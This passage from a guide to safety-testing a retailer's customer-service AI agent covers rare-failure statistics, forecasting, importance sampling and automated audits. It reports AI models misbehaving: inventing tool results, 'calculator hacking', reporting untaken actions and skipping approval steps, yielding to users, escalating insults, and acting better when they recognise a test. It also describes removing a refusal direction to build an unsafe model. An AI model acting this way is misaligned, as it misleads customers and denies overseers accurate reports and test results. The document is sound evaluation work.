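Now suppose that two of the 3,000 replies were harmful, an observed rate of 1 in 1,500. The exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval, calculated as it was for customer complaints, runs from about 1 in 12,400 to 1 in 415, or 13 to 385 harmful replies a day.

Ten failures still leave a wide range. Angell and colleagues give the example of a harmful-answer rate of 1 in 1,000, estimated from 10,000 draws. The exact interval runs from 0.48 to 1.8 per 1,000. (Their paper prints the upper end ten times too low, which would put it below the estimate itself.)

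Many testers use a simpler formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for ordinary evaluations, and it works well when, for example, a model gets 65% of 5,000 questions right. It is unreliable when failures are rare. With two failures in 3,000 replies, the lower end of the interval is below zero. With no failures, both ends are zero, even though 3,000 clean replies can't prove that the agent never fails.

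### What breaks the formula

All of this assumes that the tests are independent draws from the traffic the agent will really face. They seldom are.

In the earlier example, 99% of messages are plain and fail once in ten million replies, while 1% are odd and fail once in 10,000. The overall rate is 1.1 per million, just over the limit. If the testers write 3 million plain messages and no odd ones, they have a 74% chance of seeing no failures and will probably approve the agent. They would do much better to test only 30,000 odd messages, which would give them a 95% chance of finding a failure. That is almost the same chance as with 3 million messages drawn at random from real traffic, because only about 30,000 of those would be odd. But the testers can't use the result to estimate the overall rate unless they know which messages are odd and what share of the traffic they make up.

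Counting replies from one conversation as separate tests causes a different error. At eight replies per conversation, 3,000 replies come from 375 conversations. If an agent that turns hostile tends to stay hostile, the retailer has effectively run 375 tests, and the upper bound is 0.8% of conversations, or 160 a day, each with up to eight harmful replies.

Miller measured the size of this effect on real evaluations, using the clustered standard error from social science:

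clustered error² = ordinary error² + (1 ÷ n²) × sum of (score i − average) × (score j − average)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different answers in the same group. If answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the test gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would. On RACE-H, another reading test, the error grew by only 10%, so reviewers have to measure the effect for each test. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does these calculations.

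The clustered formula doesn't help when every reply is harmless, though, because every score then equals the average and the sum is zero. In that case, the cautious choice is to use the number of conversations as n in the 3 ÷ n rule.

Near-duplicate questions also form groups. If a tester has a model reword each of 30 complaints 100 times, the resulting 3,000 messages are worth fewer than 3,000 independent situations but more than 30, since wording alone can shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. Translations form groups too. On a mathematics test that asks each of 250 questions in ten languages, Miller's clustered standard error was nearly twice the ordinary one. Adding a Welsh copy of every English test message is a good way to compare the two languages, but it doesn't double the evidence about the agent as a whole.

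The model can also change during the test. If the provider updates it halfway through, the retailer has 1,500 clean replies from each version, and the bound for the version it will launch is 1 in 500.

The retailer's own changes are easier to overlook. Suppose the agent fails on average once in 1,000 replies, so it has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-reply test. The team finds a failure, edits the system prompt and tests again with fresh messages. If the edits do nothing useful and the team runs up to ten of these tests, the agent has a 40% chance of passing one of them. Reusing the same messages is worse, because the team may have fixed only the failures those messages caused. The final version needs a full test on messages nobody used while fixing it, and the launch document should state how many earlier versions failed.

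### New messages or repeated ones

With a budget of 3 million replies, the retailer could send 3 million different messages once each or 30,000 messages 100 times each. Miller gives a formula for the choice. If testers send n questions and sample K answers to each, then

variance of the estimated rate = (variance between questions + average variance within a question ÷ K) ÷ n

Sampling more answers to each question reduces only the variance within questions. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. A second answer to each question cuts the total variance by a third, six answers cut it by five-ninths, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions requires as many answers as sampling each one twice, but it cuts the variance by half. If new questions take no extra effort to obtain,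 adding them is always at least as good as resampling for estimating an average.

For rare failures, the size of the advantage depends on how concentrated the risk is. Both agents in this table fail once in a million replies overall.

| | Chance of a clean result: 3 million messages, once each | Chance of a clean result: 30,000 messages, 100 times each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 message in 100 is risky and fails once in 10,000 replies | 5% | 5% |
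| 1 message in 100,000 is risky and fails once in 10 replies | 5% | 74% |

Repeating messages is almost as good as testing new ones if many messages each carry a little risk. But if a few messages carry nearly all of it, a set of 30,000 will probably contain none of them, and repeating the set won't help. The retailer doesn't know which kind of agent it has, and Angell and colleagues' rewordings suggest that the risk can be very concentrated, so it is better to use most of the tests on new messages. Repetition is still right for a few situations in which a failure would be especially bad, such as a customer asking how to post a leaking battery.

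Some testers lower the temperature to make results steadier from run to run. Miller advises against this unless the agent will run at that temperature. In one example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from a third to 100% across questions. Lowering the temperature until the model always chooses the likelier answer raises the average score from 67% to 75%, so the steadier result measures a system that behaves differently from the original.

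### Forecasting from the worst messages

Counting harmful replies loses information, because a reply that was nearly harmful counts the same as any other harmless one. Anthropic's forecasting study uses a finer measure, the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single reply to a particular message shows a given behaviour. This probability can be 1 in 1,000 even if every reply to the message so far has been harmless.

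The researchers measure this probability for a modest set of messages and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set. The highest value among n messages rises as n grows, because a larger set has more chances to include a dangerous message. Anthropic compares this to predicting how cold a lake is deep down from temperatures measured at several shallow depths.

The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three standard distributions. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, after converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

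ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises as p rises. If the Gumbel assumption holds, then among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of messages above a given score falls along a straight line. Writing ψ(n) for the score that one message in n exceeds,

log(1 ÷ n) = a × ψ(n) + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then insert a larger n and solve for the score. (The paper's own solution has the wrong sign on b, so it is safer to solve this line directly.)

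Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 messages. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000, and the worst has a probability of 1 in 100,000. These two points are enough to show the arithmetic and give a = −12.63 and b = −37.77.

| Number of messages | Score of the worst | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.44 | 1 in 100,000 |
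| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.26 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −2.08 | 1 in 3,000 |

Among 100,000 messages, the retailer should expect one that is more than 30 times as risky as anything in its test. If it forecasts the whole tail, it can also estimate the chance of at least one harmful reply. That chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the messages, where p is the chance that a given message gets a harmful reply.

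Anthropic tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3 and 3.5 models. When 900 messages were used to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 messages, this fell to 72%. The average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. For a safety review, the average miss matters less than how often a method underestimates the worst case. This method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the messages instead of the highest ten.

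Another experiment is closer to the problem an operator faces. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, for example resisting a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, a choice between two options is much easier to score than a conversation, and the researchers say results may differ for open-ended prompts.

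The forecasts have weaknesses that would immediately affect a retailer. Each is fitted to only ten points, so the fit is noisy. The test set may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds. The study forecast at most three orders of magnitude ahead, but going from 1,000 messages to the retailer's 58.4 million replies a year is nearly five. The forecasts also assume that later messages come from the same mix as the test messages, so a forecast made in October doesn't cover the January rush of messages about unwanted presents.

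Measuring the elicitation probabilities can also take many replies. Finding that a message fails once in 100,000 replies takes several hundred thousand replies to the same message. Anthropic mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities, but that calculation misses the same content when it is worded differently. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 real replies per message. Those forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but they extended to no more than 10,000 messages.

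Angell and colleagues have a simpler forecast that makes no assumption about the tail's shape. If a share F of the test messages has a risk no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new messages exceeds it is 1 − F^n. This worked well when they measured 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request would have been in both groups, which made the prediction easier. The method also assigns zero chance to any message riskier than the worst one in the test, because F reaches 1 there.

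### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling attacks the cost of measurement directly. The tester builds an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful replies often, then corrects for the fact that the real model produces them rarely. Angell and colleagues use this estimate:

estimated risk = (1 ÷ k) × sum over k replies of [P(reply | real model) ÷ P(reply | unsafe version)] × harm

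The replies come from the unsafe version. Harm is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, and each reply's weight is the ratio of probabilities.

In a simplified example, a model can give only two replies, the safe "Please don't post it" and the harmful "Tape it up and post it". The real model gives the harmful reply once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each harmful reply from the unsafe version therefore has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. If 47 of 100 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, the estimated rate for the real model is 47 × 0.0002 ÷ 100 = 0.000094, close to the true rate of 0.0001. A hundred replies from the real model would almost certainly have included no harmful ones.

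To build the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues compared the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction that separates them, and partly removed it, which weakens refusal. They then made the result more like the real model, for instance by switching to the real model after the first few tokens. A completely unsafe version would be a poor choice because its replies would differ so much from the real model's that the weights would vary widely.

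The method used 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling and produced matching estimates. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a risk near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it saved the most replies where those faults were rarest. The benchmark was 10,000 plain samples per request, which is too few to check the smallest estimates.

A steady estimate doesn't show that the unsafe version covers every way the real model can fail. Suppose the real model has two kinds of harmful reply, an insult and a piece of bad advice, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000. The unsafe version insults people half the time but gives the bad advice only once in a million replies. A thousand replies from it will almost certainly contain no bad advice, and the estimate will settle at about half the true risk. If the bad advice does appear once, its weight is 50, and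 the estimate jumps to about 500 times the true risk.

### Estimators from 2026

Several groups have since tried to estimate the rates of even rarer outputs or to avoid building an unsafe version of the model. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) pursued the first goal in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare event, with a penalty that keeps the copy close enough to the original for the weights to remain stable. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs needs no harmful examples to start from, which helps when such examples are too rare to find.

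The method estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. The researchers chose those events so that they could verify the true probabilities, and the models were small (GPT-2 and a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters). It is unknown whether an insult to a customer is as easy to amplify. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Plain sampling would usually give an estimate of zero for events this rare.

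Dorman and colleagues find rare replies without using an unsafe version of the model. They cut a finished reply at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and keep or reject the result by a rule that favours higher scores on the quantity being measured. Many rounds of this yield a large collection of unusual replies, and they then correct for the bias the rule introduced. On their children's-story model, the method produced text so hard to read that it almost never appeared in about 4 million stories sampled the ordinary way. Some of the rare stories degenerated into one syllable repeated dozens of times, which suggested using a filter that counts repeated tokens and takes little compute.

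The method's weakness is that it needs a score that changes gradually. Readability does, so the search can move step by step towards harder text, but a harmful-or-harmless label doesn't show which changes bring the search closer to a harmful output. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also sample only from the real model. They start many replies at once, each with an equal share of the total probability, and pause them at intervals. They copy partial replies that look as if they might turn harmful, drop some of those that don't, and adjust the shares so that each group's total stays the same. If they split a reply with a 1% share into ten copies of 0.1% each, each copy that ends in an insult adds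 0.1% to the estimate.

The estimate is correct on average regardless of how the replies are grouped, but poor grouping makes it less efficient. For one story prompt, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and a version guided only by the harm score was less than half as efficient. On three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples each, the best version's error was 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. Those requests got harmful answers between 0.25% and 3.8% of the time, so the comparison is little evidence of how the methods perform when the rate is one in a million.

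Liu and colleagues also report that their method works better than importance sampling when someone widens the definition of harm after the test. An unsafe version of the model built for the old definition may never have produced the replies that the new one adds. When they widened a definition and reused old samples, Angell and colleagues' method was off by 58%, while the best versions of their own method were off by 1% to 2%. Replies from plain sampling can be regraded too, so the retailer has good reason to store them all.

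Researchers need a fair way to compare estimators. Suppose the true rate is one in a million, one method estimates zero and another estimates 1 in 100,000. By squared error, the estimate of zero looks 81 times better, although it would lead a company to launch without any precautions. On a logarithmic scale, the zero estimate's error is infinite, so any average that includes it is infinite too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

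That decision changed which method performed best. When overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad, Parulekar and Liu's own estimator usually did best. When underestimates were much worse, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. They worked with tiny models and single-token outputs, so the rankings may not carry over to whole replies, but the choice of method should still depend on which error does more harm. For rudeness, the retailer might want the most accurate estimate, since a false alarm delays a useful service. For advice about leaking batteries, it should prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

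### What an operator can do through a paid interface

Most of these methods need access that an operator doesn't have.

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Counting failures | Replies |
| Anthropic's forecasts | Replies, or token probabilities for the cheaper version |
| Dorman and colleagues | Replies, and a way to continue a reply from the middle |
| Liu and colleagues | The same, plus the model's activations for the best version |
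| Parulekar and Liu | The model's activations |
| Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues | The model's weights |

Dorman and colleagues suggest that outsiders could run their method through an ordinary interface. The operator would have to check that its provider's interface can continue a reply cut off partway, and pay for a very large number of tokens. For a retailer, plain counting is the realistic choice, perhaps with a rough forecast from the messages that fail most often. The retailer can also ask its provider, which has the weights, to estimate the risk for a few hundred of the most serious messages under the retailer's own system prompt. An estimate for the model without a system prompt, or with someone else's prompts, would be much less useful.

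Running 3 million tests may be affordable. If generating and grading each reply costs half a penny, the total is £15,000. Finding 3 million realistic and reasonably different messages is harder, and grading mistakes would loosen any bound on the rate of harmful replies.

Confirming that the agent encourages self-harm in no more than one in ten million replies takes 30 million clean replies, meaning replies with no such case. That is about six months of the agent's entire traffic. Confirming the stricter target of one case in ten years would take 30 years of clean traffic, because under the 3 ÷ n rule the test must run about three times as long as the period in which one case is allowed. No estimator in this section removes that problem for an operator, and even one that did would only cover the messages it was tried on.

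A company that can't show that its model is almost never harmful can often change the product and show that the customers the model might harm most are seldom left without human help. For example, the company can add software that hands customers in distress to a person. If the software is meant to catch 95% of them, a test only needs to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 20. Sixty realistic and varied messages from people in distress are enough if the software catches them all.

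The table shows roughly how many independent tests are needed to rule out each failure rate at 95% confidence, for different numbers of allowed failures. The last three rows are the retailer's limits for rudeness, for insults and unsafe handling advice, and for encouragement of self-harm.

| Rate to rule out | Harmful replies a day at that rate | No failures | One failure | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
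| 1 in 100 | 1,600 | 300 | 470 | 780 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 160 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 780,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 7.8 million |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.016 | 30 million | 47 million | 78 million |

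## Building and running the tests

A review should use two sets of test messages, because no single set can both resemble what customers send and cover the situations in which the agent is most likely to fail. Even a million test replies are of little use if either is missing. The representative set copies the mix of real traffic, and staff use it to estimate how often the agent fails. The odd set gathers difficult situations, such as gibberish, a broken refund tool or a customer who has sworn in every message, so that staff can find failures and fix them.

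### Why the odd set can't give a rate

Suppose the retailer runs 8,400 unusual test conversations and 84 contain a harmful reply. That 1% rate depends on the testers' choices as much as on the agent. If they add another 8,400 conversations that the agent handles without a harmful reply, the rate falls to 0.5%, but the agent is no safer. Applying the 1% rate to the retailer's 20,000 daily conversations would predict 200 harmful ones a day, but that would be right only if customers' conversations were as difficult as the test conversations.

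Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, also warns that the tool's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The absolute values depend on how many scenarios could bring out the behaviour, and that number is "largely arbitrary".

Testing two models on hard prompts can also wrongly predict which will fail more often in everyday use. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the hard prompts that OpenAI had collected from past misbehaviour. In everyday ChatGPT use, according to Williams and colleagues, the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

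The odd set is still essential. A reply telling someone to send a leaking battery by post is a failure wherever it turns up, and staff can work on it without knowing how often it happens.

### Replaying real conversations

The best source for the representative set is real traffic. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses it in five steps.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
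2. Discard the current model's next reply and have the new model write one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count each known kind of misbehaviour with a fixed set of graders. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

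The last step is unusual and valuable, because it turns a safety test into a prediction that can turn out to be wrong.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment to falsely claiming to have finished a task. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The final forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a stricter but imperfect test, because the researchers revised them after the model's release but before looking at how it had behaved.

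The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote the earlier ones. The simulation may therefore miss cases where the new model would have started behaving badly by the third reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. But that result concerns ChatGPT's average traffic, so an operator worried about drift should also test whole conversations.

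### How good the forecasts were

Reviewers deciding on a launch first need to know whether a kind of harm will become more or less common. Among the types of disallowed content that OpenAI also tests with hard prompts, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so for seven (54%).

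This difference rests on five cases, three of which involved extremist content. The hard prompts had elicited no extremist replies from any of the models, so they predicted no change in those three cases. The researchers counted that prediction as wrong. Thirteen cases are too few to settle how much better the simulation is. But the extremism result does show a weakness of hard prompts, because they elicited no extremist content from GPT-5.4, which produced it 4.6 times per 100,000 replies in everyday use.

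The forecast rates also followed the real ones closely. Across 60 pairs (20 categories in three releases), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5x. Some of that correlation is easy to achieve because GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000. Any forecast that separated the common faults from the rare ones would correlate fairly well.

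A tougher baseline is the simple forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It beat the baseline in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
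|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

These rates are per 100,000 replies. The method did best in the first row, where the forecast was right that a fault's rate would triple. The last row shows its worst result, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was about 21 times too low, and the old rate would have been a better guess.

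To find out why, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The simulated rates should have matched the real ones, so any gap had to come from the simulation. These gaps accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the live product. They have since corrected this.

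Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the third step. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the search for unlisted misbehaviour would have found it before release. But this is only one success, the fault was fairly common, and the researchers reached this conclusion afterwards.

These tests will probably miss the rarest harms. Williams and colleagues say that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%. OpenAI still uses adversarial testing and targeted searches to look for such failures.

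When a retailer makes a small change to an agent it already runs, last month's failure rate is a good first forecast. When a simulation gives a rate just inside the limit, the actual rate may still exceed it, because simulations are occasionally off by a factor of 20, enough to turn an estimated 1 in 100,000 into an actual 1 in 5,000.

### Conversations that look like tests

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models can hardly distinguish them from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real or a test. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for six groups of traditional tests.

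Most of the tests were identifiable by obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mislabelled as tests came from people who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. The evidence for this is strongest in tests of scheming and cheating, where models often reasoned about being tested and monitors judged that this reasoning influenced the models' behaviour. Nobody has shown that a returns agent becomes more polite when it recognises a test, but removing obvious clues takes little work. Test cases should not include order number 12345, a customer called Test User or an address on Example Street, and the customer's messages should contain some spelling mistakes.

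### Operators with no past traffic

A company launching its first agent has no past agent conversations to replay, but it may have many transcripts of customers chatting with its staff. If staff handled the retailer's 20,000 daily chats before the agent, a year of transcripts contains 7.3 million conversations and about 58 million customer messages. The retailer can check that its privacy terms allow this use, remove personal details, and have the agent write the next reply in these conversations.

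Staff transcripts differ from the conversations an agent would have in two ways. First, customers may write more curtly to a machine, and some will try things they would never try with a person. Second, an employee wrote the earlier replies, so the conversation the agent continues may be warmer than any it would have had itself. Using only the opening message of each chat avoids the second problem, because it comes before any reply.

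Williams and colleagues suspect that using only the most recent traffic would have improved their forecasts, but a retailer that launches an agent in November and samples only October chats will miss the January rush. It can also sample chats from the previous January and report the two failure rates separately.

Public conversations are a weaker substitute. WildChat contains real chats from people who accepted free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent traffic. The results correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

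An outsider can't usually see a model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to identify deception and similar faults. Without that reasoning, the average error in those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So public chats can help a retailer choose between two underlying models, but they are of little use for estimating how the retailer's own agent will behave, because few people in WildChat were trying to return a purchase.

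The third option is a small invited trial. If 300 customers each have two conversations with the agent, and all 600 pass without a failure, the retailer can rule out only a failure rate above 1 in 200. People who accept an invitation are also probably more patient than customers whose parcel is missing. The trial is still worth running because it shows how customers talk to this agent in this chat box, and each unexpected message can become a test.

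### What belongs in the odd set

For the returns agent, eight kinds of situation cover most of what past incidents and research suggest will go wrong.

| Situation | Example | Failures to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | A toddler hits the keyboard five times, or the phone line turns "kettle" into "cattle" | Mockery, or a refund for an item nobody named |
| Repeated corrections | A customer asks five times for the same postage label to be fixed | Impatience, or a false claim that the label is now right |
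| Anger and swearing | A customer swears about a parcel that is three weeks late | Sarcasm, insults, or a lecture about language |
| Distress | A widow returning a coat writes that she can't see the point of going on | Any reply other than the prepared message and a transfer to staff |
| Very long chats | The customer asks about a leaking battery after 60 replies on other things | A forgotten safety rule, or a change of tone |
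| Mixed languages | A message starts in Welsh, ends in English and includes a Polish courier notice | A wrong deadline, or a remark about the customer's English |
| Empty or broken tool results | The order lookup returns nothing, times out, or returns somebody else's order | An invented order status, or another customer's details |
| Off-topic requests | A customer asks which painkillers to take, or whether to get divorced | Advice outside the agent's job, or a cold refusal |

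Gibberish deserves its place because the AI interviewer's insults followed an invented language.

Abuse from users is common. Searchable, an analytics company, studied 8 million messages that people sent to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between September 2025 and September 2026. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) quotes its finding that a third of American users had sworn at or insulted one of them in the past year. Of every 10,000 words people sent, 19.1 were derogatory. If the retailer's customers send the agent 160,000 messages a day of about 20 words each, the same rate would mean around 6,000 derogatory words a day.

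That figure is only a rough guide, since people may behave differently with a shop. In a separate survey, reported in TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, nearly 70% of users admitted to swearing at chatbots out of frustration. The two percentages differ a lot, but at either rate swearing is a normal part of the traffic, so the representative set will contain plenty of it and the odd set can concentrate on the extreme cases.

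*近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that 52% of the hostile messages in the Searchable study came after the chatbot had ignored an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% came after a refusal or a lecture. This suggests that a test customer who asks for a label, gets the wrong one twice, and then swears is more realistic than one who swears in the first message.

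The retailer also has a business reason to test how its agent handles angry customers. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026) reports that 31% of complaints with swearing were resolved, compared with 41% of calm corrections. Rudeness may make chatbots perform worse, or people may swear more when their problems are harder to solve. The retailer can separate these explanations by sending the agent calm and angry versions of the same complaint.

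Long, angry conversations are particularly risky. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* describes a study in which ChatGPT took part in heated human disputes. It often answered rudeness with sarcasm at first, then produced insults, swear words and threats as the disputes went on. In several cases it was ruder than the humans. Desmarais (2026), in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, reports the same results. The researchers used an older model and placed it in an argument, whereas a returns agent has instructions to help. The study still shows why one angry message isn't enough of a test, so the simulated customer has to stay angry for at least eight replies.

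Broken tools affect what the model writes. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results in about 1 in 480 everyday ChatGPT replies. With this fault, the returns agent could tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the refund software has crashed.

Failing at a task can also lead a model to swear. Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026) describes a search of 200,353 runs in which 102 models worked as agents. Fourteen models swore in their reasoning, mostly when a task was going badly. The strongest word appeared in 33 graded runs, not counting those of one model that Vals AI had covered earlier. Models failed the task in 29 of those 33 runs, and the word never appeared in a message to the user.

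So this is mainly a warning for products that display the model's reasoning. It also shows that a new version can introduce a new fault. On one benchmark, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote swear words in 19 of 198 runs, while the previous version, V2.5 Pro, did so in none of 198. An operator should rerun the odd set whenever the provider changes the underlying model.

Real conversations often combine several of these situations. The eight situations make 28 pairs, few enough to write a test for each. The most useful pair to test may be a broken tool and repeated corrections, because the customer keeps asking for something the agent can't do.

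### People, simulated customers and automated audits

Somebody or something has to play the customer. The usual choices have different strengths.

| Method | Cost | What it covers well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | Highest, at several pounds a conversation | Tone, humour, company policy, and ideas nobody wrote down | Rare failures, because people can hold only a few hundred conversations |
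| Simulated customers | Pennies a conversation | Thousands of whole conversations, in any language, repeated exactly | The ways real people write and lose patience |
| Automated audits | Somewhere in between | Long searches for one kind of failure, including misuse of tools | Anything outside the auditor's instructions, and behaviour that changes when a model recognises a test |

Human testers who know the subject are the most likely to notice when an answer sounds right but is wrong. In a discussion published by Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing, one speaker says New York could have asked staff from the relevant city agencies to try its MyCity chatbot before launch. At least one agency publicly corrected the chatbot afterwards. The retailer could likewise ask its own returns staff, who know that the Christmas deadline differs from the usual one, and which customers cause trouble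 and how.

A model can play the customer, and it costs little enough to run overnight. Its instructions should include a goal, a mood, a writing style and a reason to give up. By default, it will probably write complete sentences and thank the agent for its patience, unlike many real customers. Testers can make it more realistic by giving it a few real chats to imitate and by comparing its messages with real ones for length, spelling and swearing.

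An automated audit goes further, because the model running it searches for failures. The best-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025. Each audit involves three models. The auditor receives a short written scenario, called a seed instruction, then plays the user and invents any tool results. The target is the model under test. The judge reads the finished conversation and scores it for deception, flattery and other faults. Audits lasted up to 30 turns in the experiments reported in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026).

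Anthropic argues that the possible behaviours are far too many and too complex for researchers to test by hand. That is a good reason to add automated audits, but it doesn't make them complete. Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 seed instructions for a total of 181. They cover subjects such as collusion between agents and cooperation with harmful requests. A retailer can't expect them to cover its refund policy, so it has to write its own seed instructions for that.

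Anthropic advises giving the auditor concrete names, places and background, because the auditor otherwise fills gaps with implausible details. The opportunity to misbehave should come late in the conversation and shouldn't be too obvious. For the returns agent, a seed might describe a customer in Cardiff who bought a kettle on 3 January, has already sent it back, and wants to know whether the refund has gone through. The seed might also specify that the order lookup fails twice. Anthropic also suggests trying drafts on an older model that misbehaves more readily. If even that model behaves perfectly, the scenario may be unable to reveal the fault.

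### How realistic the audits are

Most audits can still be told apart from real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed models pairs of conversations, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the models would pick the audit half the time. They picked it 14% of the time with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5.

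The researchers then had the auditor draft several versions of each message, revise them after criticism from a copy of the target model, and send the most realistic one. The audits' win rates rose to 23%, 26%, 7% and 6%. This cost about as much as letting the auditor continue for 235 turns instead of 30. The extra turns found worse behaviour but produced less realistic conversations. For an operator that mainly wants failures to fix, more turns are probably a better use of the money.

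Realistic audits also found different failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused blunt requests for something harmful, but it went along more often when the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually. Both Claude models tended to give way when a sympathetic user disagreed with them once. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes reported actions it hadn't taken and skipped approval steps. A returns desk faces all of these risks. The retailer should test what the agent does when a pleasant customer says once that the refund deadline must be wrong.

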